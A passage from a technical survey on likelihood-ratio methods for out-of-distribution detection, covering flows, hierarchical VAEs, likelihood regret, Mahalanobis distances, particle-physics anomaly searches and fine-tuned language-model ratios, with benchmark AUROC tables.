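That can go wrong when familiar images are ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, with poker chips as the outliers. One side of the coin is the same for every country, so a photograph of that side leaves all countries equally likely. The bracket is zero, and the coin gets the same score as a poker chip. A detector based on $r(x)$ alone would easily separate the two.

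The extra factor did not worsen detection on the usual benchmarks. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several methods in five settings, with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. Outlier exposure accepted 19.5 percent of OOD images on average. A familiar-or-broad classifier that shared its network with an ordinary classifier accepted 18.9 percent, and multiplying its output by the class confidence lowered this to 18.4 percent. The differences are small because all of these methods estimate $r(x)$ using the same outliers.

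### Searches for new particles

Particle physicists use the same ratio with the roles reversed. At the Large Hadron Collider, nearly all recorded collisions come from known processes, which physicists call the background. In their ratio, the denominator is therefore the familiar class. The numerator is the density of the recorded data, which may include a few collisions that produced an unknown particle. Das, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection*, use the score

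$$R(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_B(x)}$$

and look for anomalies among the collisions with high values.

This avoids guessing what the anomalies look like. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the recorded collisions come from a new particle with density $p_S$. Then

$$R(x) = \frac{(1-f)\,p_B(x) + f\,p_S(x)}{p_B(x)} = 1 - f + f\,\frac{p_S(x)}{p_B(x)}$$

For any $f$ above zero, $R$ ranks collisions exactly as $p_S/p_B$ does, which by the Neyman–Pearson lemma is the best possible ranking. The physicists don't need to know $f$ or $p_S$, because the anomalies in the data supply the alternative. But the method requires a large batch of data that already contains some anomalies, which a detector that has to judge one image as it arrives doesn't have.

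The ratio again comes from a classifier, here an ensemble of decision trees that learns to separate the recorded data from a sample of pure background. Nobody has such a sample for real collisions, so physicists using a method called CWoLa (classification without labels) hunting take a substitute from the same recording. If a collision produces a new heavy particle that decays into two jets, or sprays of particles, the jets' combined mass should be close to the particle's own mass. Das and colleagues define a window from 3.3 to 3.7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) and train the classifier to separate collisions inside it from those in the strips 0.2 TeV wide on either side.

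This method assumes that the new particle shows up mainly inside the window and that the classifier's features don't depend on the jet mass. If the features did depend on it, the classifier could tell the window from the strips even without a new particle. Das and colleagues note that mild dependence usually causes little harm and that more elaborate ways of building the background sample can handle stronger dependence.

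The choice of features still limits which particles a search can find. In principle, using the raw measurements of every particle in the jets requires the fewest assumptions, but in practice it often works less well than using a few well-chosen summaries of the jets' structure. Das and colleagues gave the classifier a very large set of such summaries and tested it on six kinds of simulated particles. On average, the large set improved sensitivity by a factor of about 2.5 over a standard small set.

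The classifier's score still does not help the search when the signal is very weak. The window in the simulations contains 120,000 collisions, and random variation alone changes such a count by about 350, or 0.3 percent. If a new particle adds too few collisions relative to this variation, the classifier cannot tell the data from the background.

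## Ratios built from a single model

One trained model can supply both terms of a likelihood ratio. Goodier and Campbell's diffusion score already did this, using part of a model's training loss as the background term for the full loss. Similar methods for flows and VAEs compare parts of one model, or the same model before and after it adapts to the test image. They don't require corrupted data, a compressor or a broad image collection.

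### The last scale of a flow

A Glow flow processes an image in stages called scales. In the version that Schirrmeister and colleagues use, the first scale rearranges a 32 by 32 color image into a 16 by 16 grid with 12 values per cell and transforms it. Half of the values form the first part of the code, $z_1$, and the other half, $h_1$, goes to the second scale. The second scale works on an 8 by 8 grid and splits its output in half, into $z_2$ and $h_2$. The third scale turns $h_2$ into $z_3$ on a 4 by 4 grid. Of the 3,072 values in the code, 1,536 belong to $z_1$ and 768 each to $z_2$ and $z_3$.

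Each scale has its own Gaussian term and volume term, so the log-likelihood is a sum over scales:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \log p_Z(z_i) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|$$

Here $h_0$ is the image and $y_i$ is the whole output of scale $i$. The detector uses only $c_3(x)$ and flags inputs for which it is low. Since $c_3$ equals the full log-likelihood minus $c_1 + c_2$, the first two scales serve as the background. The score takes no more computation than the plain likelihood.

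The first two scales behave as a background should, in that their contributions depend little on the training data. For Glow models trained on different data sets, the full log-likelihoods had a mean correlation of 0.99, but the last-scale contributions had a mean correlation of only 0.26. The contributions of the first two scales also vary over a much wider range, so they dominate the total. To see what each part of the code controls, Schirrmeister and colleagues combined $z_1$ and $z_2$ from a house number with $z_3$ from a CIFAR-10 photograph and ran the flow backwards, which produced an image showing the object from the photograph.

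The table gives AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, with the two-model ratio from the previous section for comparison.

| OOD data | All scales | First scale | Second scale | Last scale | Ratio to Tiny Images model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.565 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.668 |

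The last scale does almost as well as the ratio on SVHN and somewhat worse on the other two sets. Combining the two methods doesn't reliably help. Dividing the last-scale term by the same term from the Tiny Images model lowered the AUROC to 0.836 on SVHN and 0.751 on LSUN but raised it to 0.661 on CIFAR-100.

In theory, the last-scale score is weaker than a true ratio. By the change-of-variables formula, $c_3(x)$ is exactly the log-density the model assigns to $h_2$. The method therefore applies Bishop's rule to a learned summary of 768 values, and neither the entropy nor the dependence on coordinates cancels. The method works to the extent that $h_2$ leaves out the fine detail that makes simple images likely.

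This requires the familiar and unfamiliar images to differ in their overall content. On the brain scans, the last scale scored only 0.592, a little better than the full likelihood but worse than the ratio to the Tiny Images model. Schirrmeister and colleagues had expected a weak result because the familiar and unfamiliar scans differ in recording mode rather than type of object.

### Two bounds from a hierarchical autoencoder

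A VAE has an encoder $q(z \mid x)$, which guesses the code behind an image, as well as a decoder $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ and a prior distribution $p(z)$ over codes. The lower bound that it provides on the log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] = \log p_\theta(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x),\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)$$

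The posterior $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the exact distribution over codes that the decoder and prior imply for this image. The bound is lower than the log-likelihood by the encoder's error in approximating this posterior.

A hierarchical VAE stacks codes, from $z_1$ next to the image up to $z_L$ at the top. To generate an image, it draws $z_L$, then draws each lower code from a distribution that depends on the code above it, and then decodes $z_1$. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, propose that the lowest codes hold generic detail and the highest ones hold meaning. Their model trained on Fashion-MNIST reconstructed handwritten digits well from all its codes. When they kept only the upper codes and had the model generate the lower ones, the digits looked increasingly like clothes. In a model trained on CelebA faces, sunglasses first turned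 into ordinary glasses and then disappeared.

The ordinary bound barely registers such changes, because the lowest code is far larger than the others. In the Fashion-MNIST model, $z_1$ has 1,568 values, $z_2$ has 16 and $z_3$ has 8. Havtorn and colleagues therefore compute a score that depends on how well the upper codes predict the rest:

1. Encode the image and compute the ordinary bound $\mathcal{L}$.
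2. Keep the encoder's codes above some level $k$, draw the codes $z_1$ to $z_k$ from the model's own conditional distributions, and compute a second bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$.
3. Subtract the second bound from the first and flag high values.

Flagging a high $\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{>k}$ is the same as flagging a low $\mathcal{L}^{>k} - \mathcal{L}$. The full model therefore serves as the background model for a version of itself that samples the lowest $k$ latent variables from their conditional prior instead of inferring them from the input.

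The second bound also equals the log-likelihood minus a KL divergence, so the subtraction cancels $\log p_\theta(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{>k} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{\le k} \mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k} \mid x),\; p_\theta(z \mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x),\; p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)$$

The last term is the encoder's error again. A weighted average over many encoder samples can shrink it, bringing $\mathcal{L}$ closer to the true log-likelihood. This leaves the mismatch between the lower codes that the model predicts and the ones needed to represent the image. The mismatch should be small for a shirt, whose details follow from its upper codes, and large for a digit.

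Guessing $z_1$ raised the average bits per dimension from 0.420 to 0.476 for clothes and from 0.317 to 0.601 for digits, which fits this account. The AUROC rose from 0.268 with the ordinary bound to 0.964 with the difference between the bounds, and to 0.984 with 250 samples per image. The second bound alone reached at most 0.712, so the subtraction is essential. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.811, and a deeper model called BIVA, with ten levels of codes, reached 0.891.

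Only one model has to be trained, but scoring an image at every level takes $L-1$ passes through it, or nine for BIVA. Using many samples per image adds more computation.

### Choosing the level

A poor choice of $k$ can reverse the ranking. In the smaller CIFAR-10 model, guessing only $z_1$ adds an average of 14.1 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 7.6 for SVHN, so SVHN wrongly appears more in-distribution than CIFAR-10. Guessing both $z_1$ and $z_2$ adds 50.6 and 61.4 bits, which ranks the two datasets correctly. The averages for BIVA reverse in the same way between these two levels.

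For each OOD set, Havtorn and colleagues report the level with the highest AUROC. Training is fully unsupervised, but choosing the level this way requires knowledge of the OOD data. For practical use, they suggest computing the score at every level and flagging an image if any score differs significantly from the usual values for familiar data, but the published AUROCs do not test this rule.

They also acknowledge that the score would probably fail if the unfamiliar data differed only in low-level statistics. For such cases they propose a mirrored bound, which keeps the encoder's lower codes and draws the upper ones from the prior. They leave testing it to future work.

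Training does not guarantee that the upper codes capture meaning. *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* (2017) argues that, unlike image classifiers, typical hierarchical VAEs do not learn increasingly abstract features. *Missing Data Imputation and Acquisition with Deep Hierarchical Models* (2022) describes a related problem, posterior collapse, in which a model with a powerful decoder uses only its lowest codes. The upper codes would then contain no information about the image, and the second bound would measure only how well a random guess fits the image. Havtorn and colleagues counter this with connections that skip levels and a training loss that lets each code carry 2 nats of information without penalty.

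The method also needs a model in which each code depends on the one above. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) builds its hierarchy differently and notes that the ratio is hard to apply there. The paper's own score reached 0.897 on clothes against digits, below the ratio's 0.984.

### Refitting the encoder to one image

Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues developed for ordinary VAEs, measures how much the model could improve on a single test image:

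1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained encoder.
2. Adjust the encoder's weights for 100 optimization steps to maximize the bound for this one image, keeping the decoder fixed.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate. High values are suspicious.

The background is the refitted model, which shows how well the same decoder could describe the image with a better code. The method assumes that the trained encoder is already close to optimal for familiar images but not for unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't require any particular layer to represent meaning.

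With $\hat q_x$ for the refitted encoder, the difference between the two bounds is

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x),\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat q_x(z),\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)$$

The decoder hasn't changed, so the log-likelihood cancels here too, and the regret is the part of the encoder's error that refitting removes. In practice, Xiao and colleagues estimate each log-likelihood from several weighted samples. With enough samples, both estimates would approach the same $\log p_\theta(x)$ and the regret would vanish, so the method works only while the estimates are imprecise. The hierarchical ratio avoids this problem because its second bound stays loose.

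Refitting raised the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and from 0.193 to 0.875 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was only 0.691 on LSUN scenes and 0.714 on CelebA faces. Xiao and colleagues attribute these lower scores to textures that resemble those of CIFAR-10. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, the regret had an AUROC of 0.924, below the plain likelihood's 0.982.

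The method works only if the decoder stays fixed. When Xiao and colleagues refitted it along with the encoder, the AUROC fell to 0.124 on clothes against digits and to 0.195 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They explain that the full network can overfit any single image, familiar or not, while the narrow code limits how much refitting the encoder alone can improve the fit. Flows have no such bottleneck, so the method does not apply to them directly. The score is also weaker when the VAE overfits its training set, because the encoder is then further from optimal on new images of the familiar kind. Quadrupling the VAE's channels lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.875 to 0.790.

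The refitting takes less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as the likelihood estimate. Bomatter and colleagues still consider the extra optimization a drawback because it makes the model slower and more complicated to use.

### How strongly an image pulls on the parameters

Choi and colleagues avoid refitting by estimating its effect. They ask how much the model's parameters would improve if the test image joined the $N$ training images $X$. Let $\theta_0$ be the best parameters for the training set and $\theta_1$ the best ones after adding the image. The quantity of interest is another log-ratio:

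$$\log p(\theta_1 \mid X, x) - \log p(\theta_0 \mid X, x)$$

Expanding it to second order around $\theta_0$ makes it unnecessary to find $\theta_1$. Write $s(x)$ for the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, and $F$ for the average of $s\,s^\top$ over familiar images, known as the Fisher information matrix. For large $N$, the best change in the parameters is about $F^{-1}s(x)/N$, and the log-ratio is proportional to

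$$S(x) = s(x)^\top F^{-1} s(x)$$

The gradient describes how training on the image would change the parameters. $F^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which familiar images also have large gradients, so those images' gradients serve as the background. Since $F$ can be computed in advance, each test image needs only one backward pass.

The earlier Gaussian example, with 3,072 values of variance 1, shows why this can catch inputs whose likelihood is too high. If the model's only parameter is the variance, shared by all values, then

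$$S(x) = \frac{\left(\lVert x \rVert^2 - 3072\right)^2}{6144}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared values. The average score is 1 for familiar data, 864 for the narrow data and about 13,840 for the wide data. It is 63 for data with variance 1.2, which the mixture of two backgrounds missed. But if the parameters are the 3,072 means instead, the score becomes $\lVert x \rVert^2$, which gives the same ranking as the plain likelihood and misses the narrow data. The method can detect only differences that the model's parameters are able to express.

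A real network has millions of parameters, so $F$ is too large to invert. Choi and colleagues approximate $F$ separately for each layer and compute one score per layer. They standardize each score by its mean and standard deviation on familiar images and use the largest as the final score, which they call ROSE. In their tests, ROSE processed about 110 images per second on one graphics card, compared with 2.5 for likelihood regret.

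| Familiar / OOD data | VAE, plain likelihood | VAE, regret | VAE, ROSE | Glow, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.161 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.081 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.428 | 0.682 | 0.778 | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.595 | 0.513 | 0.526 | 0.730 |

On the CelebA faces of varying brightness, ROSE did much better than corrupted backgrounds. Its AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976 over the whole range.

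However, ROSE with a VAE is close to guessing on LSUN and does worse than the plain likelihood. With Glow, it barely detects digits among clothes, although a background model trained on mutated images reached 0.850 with the same type of model. The derivation of ROSE assumes that training has found the best parameters, and Choi and colleagues suspect that their CIFAR-10 VAE is further from this optimum than their VAE for the simpler Fashion-MNIST.

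### Later tests and successors

*Resultant* compares several of these scores on the usual hard pairs and their reverses. The comparison includes both an adaptive successor to the hierarchical ratio and *Resultant*'s own repair, the post-hoc prior. The table gives AUROCs.

| Familiar / OOD data | Plain likelihood | Hierarchical ratio | Adaptive ratio | Regret | Post-hoc prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
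| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.249 | 0.891 | 0.942 | 0.855 | 0.396 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.235 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.077 | 0.523 | 0.867 | 0.349 | 0.244 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.401 | 0.580 | 0.705 | 0.695 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.642 | 0.347 | 0.948 | 0.999 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 0.805 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The hierarchical ratio does well on the two pairs it became known for and poorly on most others. Havtorn and colleagues reported 0.939 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.999 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, far above the 0.642 and 0.805 here. The choice of level may explain part of the difference, since *Resultant* describes the method as fixing $k$ beforehand. The adaptive ratio improves detection of SVHN, but when SVHN is the training set, it ranks most CIFAR-10 photographs as more familiar than house numbers. The result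 for regret falls from 0.855 to 0.349 when CIFAR-100 replaces CIFAR-10 as the training set, although the two contain similar photographs. This suggests that regret depends heavily on the particular encoder.

The post-hoc prior replaces the VAE's original prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian. The ordinary bound penalizes an image whose code is unlikely under the original prior. But the training images' codes fill only part of that Gaussian, so an unfamiliar image can have a code in the unused part without much penalty. *Resultant* therefore fits a second model, an LSTM, to the training images' codes after the VAE is trained, and uses it as the new prior.

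In the table, the post-hoc prior never does worse than the plain likelihood, but it still misses most of the house numbers in SVHN. Adding *Resultant*'s complexity correction, which penalizes images that are simpler or more complex than the average training image, raises the AUROC on SVHN to 0.945 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and to 0.883 with CIFAR-100. When SVHN is the familiar data, the AUROC stays at 0.999 on both CIFAR datasets.

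DiffPath, a method for diffusion models, replaces the likelihood with measures of how fast the path from an image to noise changes and how sharply it curves. Bomatter and colleagues report that its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the lower-resolution images to match the others, and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. Enlarging an image blurs it, so the near-perfect score came from detecting blur.

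## Ratios over learned features and text

A detector can fit its density model to a trained classifier's feature vectors instead of to pixels. The classifier's last layer before the class scores turns an image into such a vector, typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and images of the same class tend to have similar vectors. A score computed on pixels has to cancel the effects of blur, brightness and simplicity, but the classifier has already discarded much of the information about these properties.

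### The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version

The simplest density model for features is a Gaussian. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed fitting one to the feature vectors of each class, with a separate mean $\mu_k$ for each class $k$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector $z$ to class $k$ is

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

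A difference counts for more in directions where familiar vectors vary little. The detector flags inputs that are far from even the nearest class.

This distance separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers well but often fails on near-OOD data, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Jie Ren had also led the 2019 work on mutated backgrounds, and the fix again adds a background model. It is a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, fitted to all the training vectors without regard to class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

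$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

and the detector flags inputs for which even the smallest of these differences is high. Since the logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared distance plus a constant,

$$\log\frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}$$

The last term is the same for every input and class, so the relative distance ranks inputs exactly as the largest log-likelihood ratio does. The background needs no extra data and has no settings to tune.

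An example with two features shows the effect. Suppose two equally common classes have means $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, with variance 1 in each feature. Over both classes together, the first feature has variance 1 + 9 = 10 and the second has variance 1. The squared distance to the nearer class is $(|z_1|-3)^2 + z_2^2$, and the squared distance to the background is $z_1^2/10 + z_2^2$.

| Input | Features | Distance to nearest class | Distance to background | Relative distance |
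|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, unusual second feature | (3, 2.5) | 6.25 | 7.15 | −0.9 |
| Unfamiliar, between the classes | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Unfamiliar, extreme second feature | (3, 10) | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |

The plain distance ranks the familiar input as more suspicious than the one between the classes, and the relative distance reverses this order. The second feature cancels out of the relative distance because it has the same distribution in both classes. As a result, the relative distance also misses the third input, which the plain distance would have easily detected. The relative distance can only detect anomalies in features that distinguish the familiar classes from each other.

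Ordinary variation in many shared features obscures the useful ones. Ren and colleagues simulated 1,024 features, only the first of which differed between two classes. That feature's values centered on −1 and 1 for familiar inputs and on −3 and 3 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25. An unfamiliar input is about 8 standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the difference between the squared distances of two random inputs has a standard deviation of about 66, mostly from the other 1,023 features. The plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.831, and the relative distance reached 1.000.

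Real networks show a similar pattern. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, CIFAR-10 images were unusually far away in the 120 directions where features vary most. In all the other directions, they were about as far away as familiar images. The table gives AUROCs for several networks. CLINC is a collection of short requests to a virtual assistant, and BERT is a language model from 2018.

| Familiar / OOD data | Network | Plain distance | Relative distance |
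|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ResNet trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CLINC / unsupported requests | BERT, pretrained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC / unsupported requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Known / new bacteria | Convolutional network from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
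| Known / new bacteria | BERT-style DNA model, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |

Fine-tuning on the familiar classes makes the background mostly unnecessary, except on DNA. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that don't help distinguish the classes, which would leave little for the background to cancel. On DNA, the relative distance is much better than the plain one but still falls short of the 0.755 that the ratio of two LSTMs reached on this benchmark.

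Both distances assume that the features are Gaussian with the same covariance in every class. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers and found that the features of many violate both assumptions. In particular, feature vectors varied in length far more than they would under a Gaussian. Short vectors had small distances whether or not the image was familiar, and images of a single color often produced short vectors. Distances computed on features can therefore still favor simple images, as densities computed on pixels do.

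They propose scaling every vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. With thresholds that accept 95 percent of familiar images, the plain distance then accepted an average of 34.9 percent of OOD images, down from 42.5 percent. The relative distance improved less, from 41.8 to 38.9 percent, so with scaled features, including the background made detection worse on average. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) improved both distances on near-OOD images by adjusting the covariance estimate instead.

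### Diffusion models fitted to features

To avoid the Gaussian assumption, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, fitted diffusion models, which are more flexible, to the features of existing image encoders. They flagged inputs with low likelihoods and used no background model. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. The table gives AUROCs with ImageNet photographs as the familiar data, averaged over four OOD collections. The last column is for a simpler score, the distance to nearby training vectors.

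| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest-neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE, trained without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |

The encoder matters more than the density model. With MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, likelihoods tended to be higher for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals than for the in-distribution ImageNet images, giving an AUROC of 0.414. The nearest-neighbor distance scored 0.480 on the same pair, so the features are probably the cause. The encoder also mattered for microscope images, where Ding and colleagues treated tissue without tumors as in-distribution. The likelihood detected tumors with an AUROC of 0.894 using an encoder trained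 on microscope images, but only 0.613 using DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

On DINOv2 features, diffusion models that fitted the in-distribution data better also detected OOD images better. This is encouraging because, on pixels, a worse density model could be the better detector.

Järve and colleagues got less convincing results with the features of a smaller classifier, a ResNet-18. In their benchmark, the relative Mahalanobis distance did better than the diffusion likelihood on near-OOD data for all three training sets, with AUROCs of 0.898 against 0.873 for CIFAR-10, 0.802 against 0.762 for CIFAR-100, and 0.826 against 0.522 for ImageNet-200. The 0.522 can't be due only to the number of classes, since Ding and colleagues' models handled 1,000.

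Neither study divided its diffusion likelihood by a background, so neither shows how much a ratio would add. Two smaller results suggest that some correction still helps. When Ren and colleagues replaced their Gaussians with normalizing flows on CIFAR-100 features, dividing by a background flow raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.761 to 0.783. When Järve and colleagues dropped the volume term of the likelihood and kept only the Gaussian term, the near-OOD result rose from 0.873 to 0.894 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.522 to 0.591 for ImageNet-200, but barely changed for CIFAR-100. The plain likelihood fails much less badly on good features than on pixels, so a ratio can improve it less.

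### Why long texts look unfamiliar

Language models are autoregressive, so the log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each term is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the total. At an average of −3 nats per token, a 20-token sentence scores −60 and a 300-token post scores −900, regardless of topic.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, show how badly likelihood can mislead a detector when texts differ in length. They used posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as familiar data, and their OOD data included much shorter sentences from film reviews. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.008, which means it almost always ranked the short sentences as more familiar than the posts.

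Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens removes the direct effect of length. The usual measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the negative of this average. It still depends on how common the words are and how predictable their order is, so a stock phrase has low perplexity in almost any context.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested whether the perplexity of a model's own output could detect OOD inputs. For a model trained to summarize BBC articles, the AUROC for detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail was 0.417. According to earlier work they cite, such models often respond to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", a fluent sentence that may well have low perplexity. In English-to-French translation, perplexity was competitive with feature-based scores, with an average AUROC of 0.723 over eight OOD sets. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference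 to the tasks. An article has many good summaries, so the model's predictions are uncertain even for familiar articles, whereas a sentence has relatively few good translations.

Detectors of AI-written text have a related problem, because formal human prose is also predictable. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that raw perplexity wrongly flags such prose as machine-written. Dividing by the likelihood under a model of human text raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 when the human examples were New York Times articles. The 0.992 comes from the denominator weight that worked best, and the correction made the detector worse at recognizing text from different AI models.

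### Dividing a fine-tuned model by its original

Many organizations adapt a general language model to their own field by fine-tuning it, meaning that they continue its training on a smaller, specialized collection. They then have both models needed for a ratio. Zhang and colleagues use the original as the background:

1. Take a pretrained language model and keep an unchanged copy.
2. Fine-tune the other copy on familiar text. This requires no class labels and no OOD examples.
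3. Run a new text through both models and record the log-probability that each gives to every token.
4. Add up the differences and flag the text if the total is low.

With $p_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned model and $p_{\text{pre}}$ for the original, the score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{ft}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{pre}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right]$$

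Suppose the familiar texts are requests to a bank. If the fine-tuned model assigns the word "the" a probability of 0.31 and the original model assigns it 0.30, the word adds 0.03 nats to the log-likelihood ratio. If the fine-tuned model assigns "savings" a probability of 0.20 and the original assigns it 0.02, that word adds 2.3 nats. Common words therefore contribute little, and the total depends mostly on words whose probability fine-tuning changed substantially.

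The underlying assumption is that OOD text is ordinary human language, which a model trained on trillions of tokens should describe well. The plain likelihood implicitly uses a uniform background, which for text would be random strings. Schirrmeister and colleagues built their ratio for images the same way, by fine-tuning a copy of the background model.

The idea predates today's large models. For dialogue systems, Gangal and colleagues (2020) used the ratio of two LSTMs' likelihoods, with the background model trained on random combinations of words. Jin and colleagues (2022) tried the ratio between a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the original, but found that it performed worse than their own contrastive learning method. Zhang and colleagues re-ran both groups' methods on three datasets of short requests to virtual assistants, in which the OOD requests come from the same domain as the in-distribution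 ones but have different purposes. The method in the last row uses class labels, which the other methods don't need.

| Method | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangal and colleagues, two LSTMs | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Jin and colleagues, contrastive learning | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain likelihood | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Llama 2 7B, ratio | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
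| Mahalanobis distance with labels | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The ratio beats the plain likelihood and the two earlier methods on all three. On CLINC150, which has 150 familiar classes, the labeled method does much better, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it benefits from having many labels. They credit the improvement over the GPT-2 ratio to larger models. But going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference on these data, so most of the improvement must come from increases at smaller sizes or from better training.

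The ratio was nearly perfect on far-OOD data. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar collection, it scored 1.000 on the short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews, and sentence pairs from a test of logical inference. The task is too easy to distinguish good methods. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reached 0.997 with the same familiar collection, using the Mahalanobis distance on features of the first Llama model without fine-tuning.

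Length may also contribute to these scores, because the ratio is a sum over tokens too. If fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of familiar posts by 0.2 nats per token, a 300-token post scores 60. A 20-token sentence would need an increase of 3 nats per token to match it, so short texts would look unfamiliar almost regardless of content. The full-length reviews are better evidence for the ratio, because the plain likelihood scored 0.755 on them and the length difference is less extreme.

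Controlling for length can greatly lower a score's measured performance. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested several scores based on the internal features of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025. One score detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but only 0.530 when normal and spam messages had similar lengths. Saghir did not test the ratio from Zhang and colleagues, who used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, in their experiments. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists their ratio among the main approaches for language models.

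### Spam and questions

Spam tests the assumption that OOD text is ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B only on legitimate messages and compared this with a second version in which they also fine-tuned the background model on spam.

| Messages | Plain likelihood | Ratio to original model | Ratio to model fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
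| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

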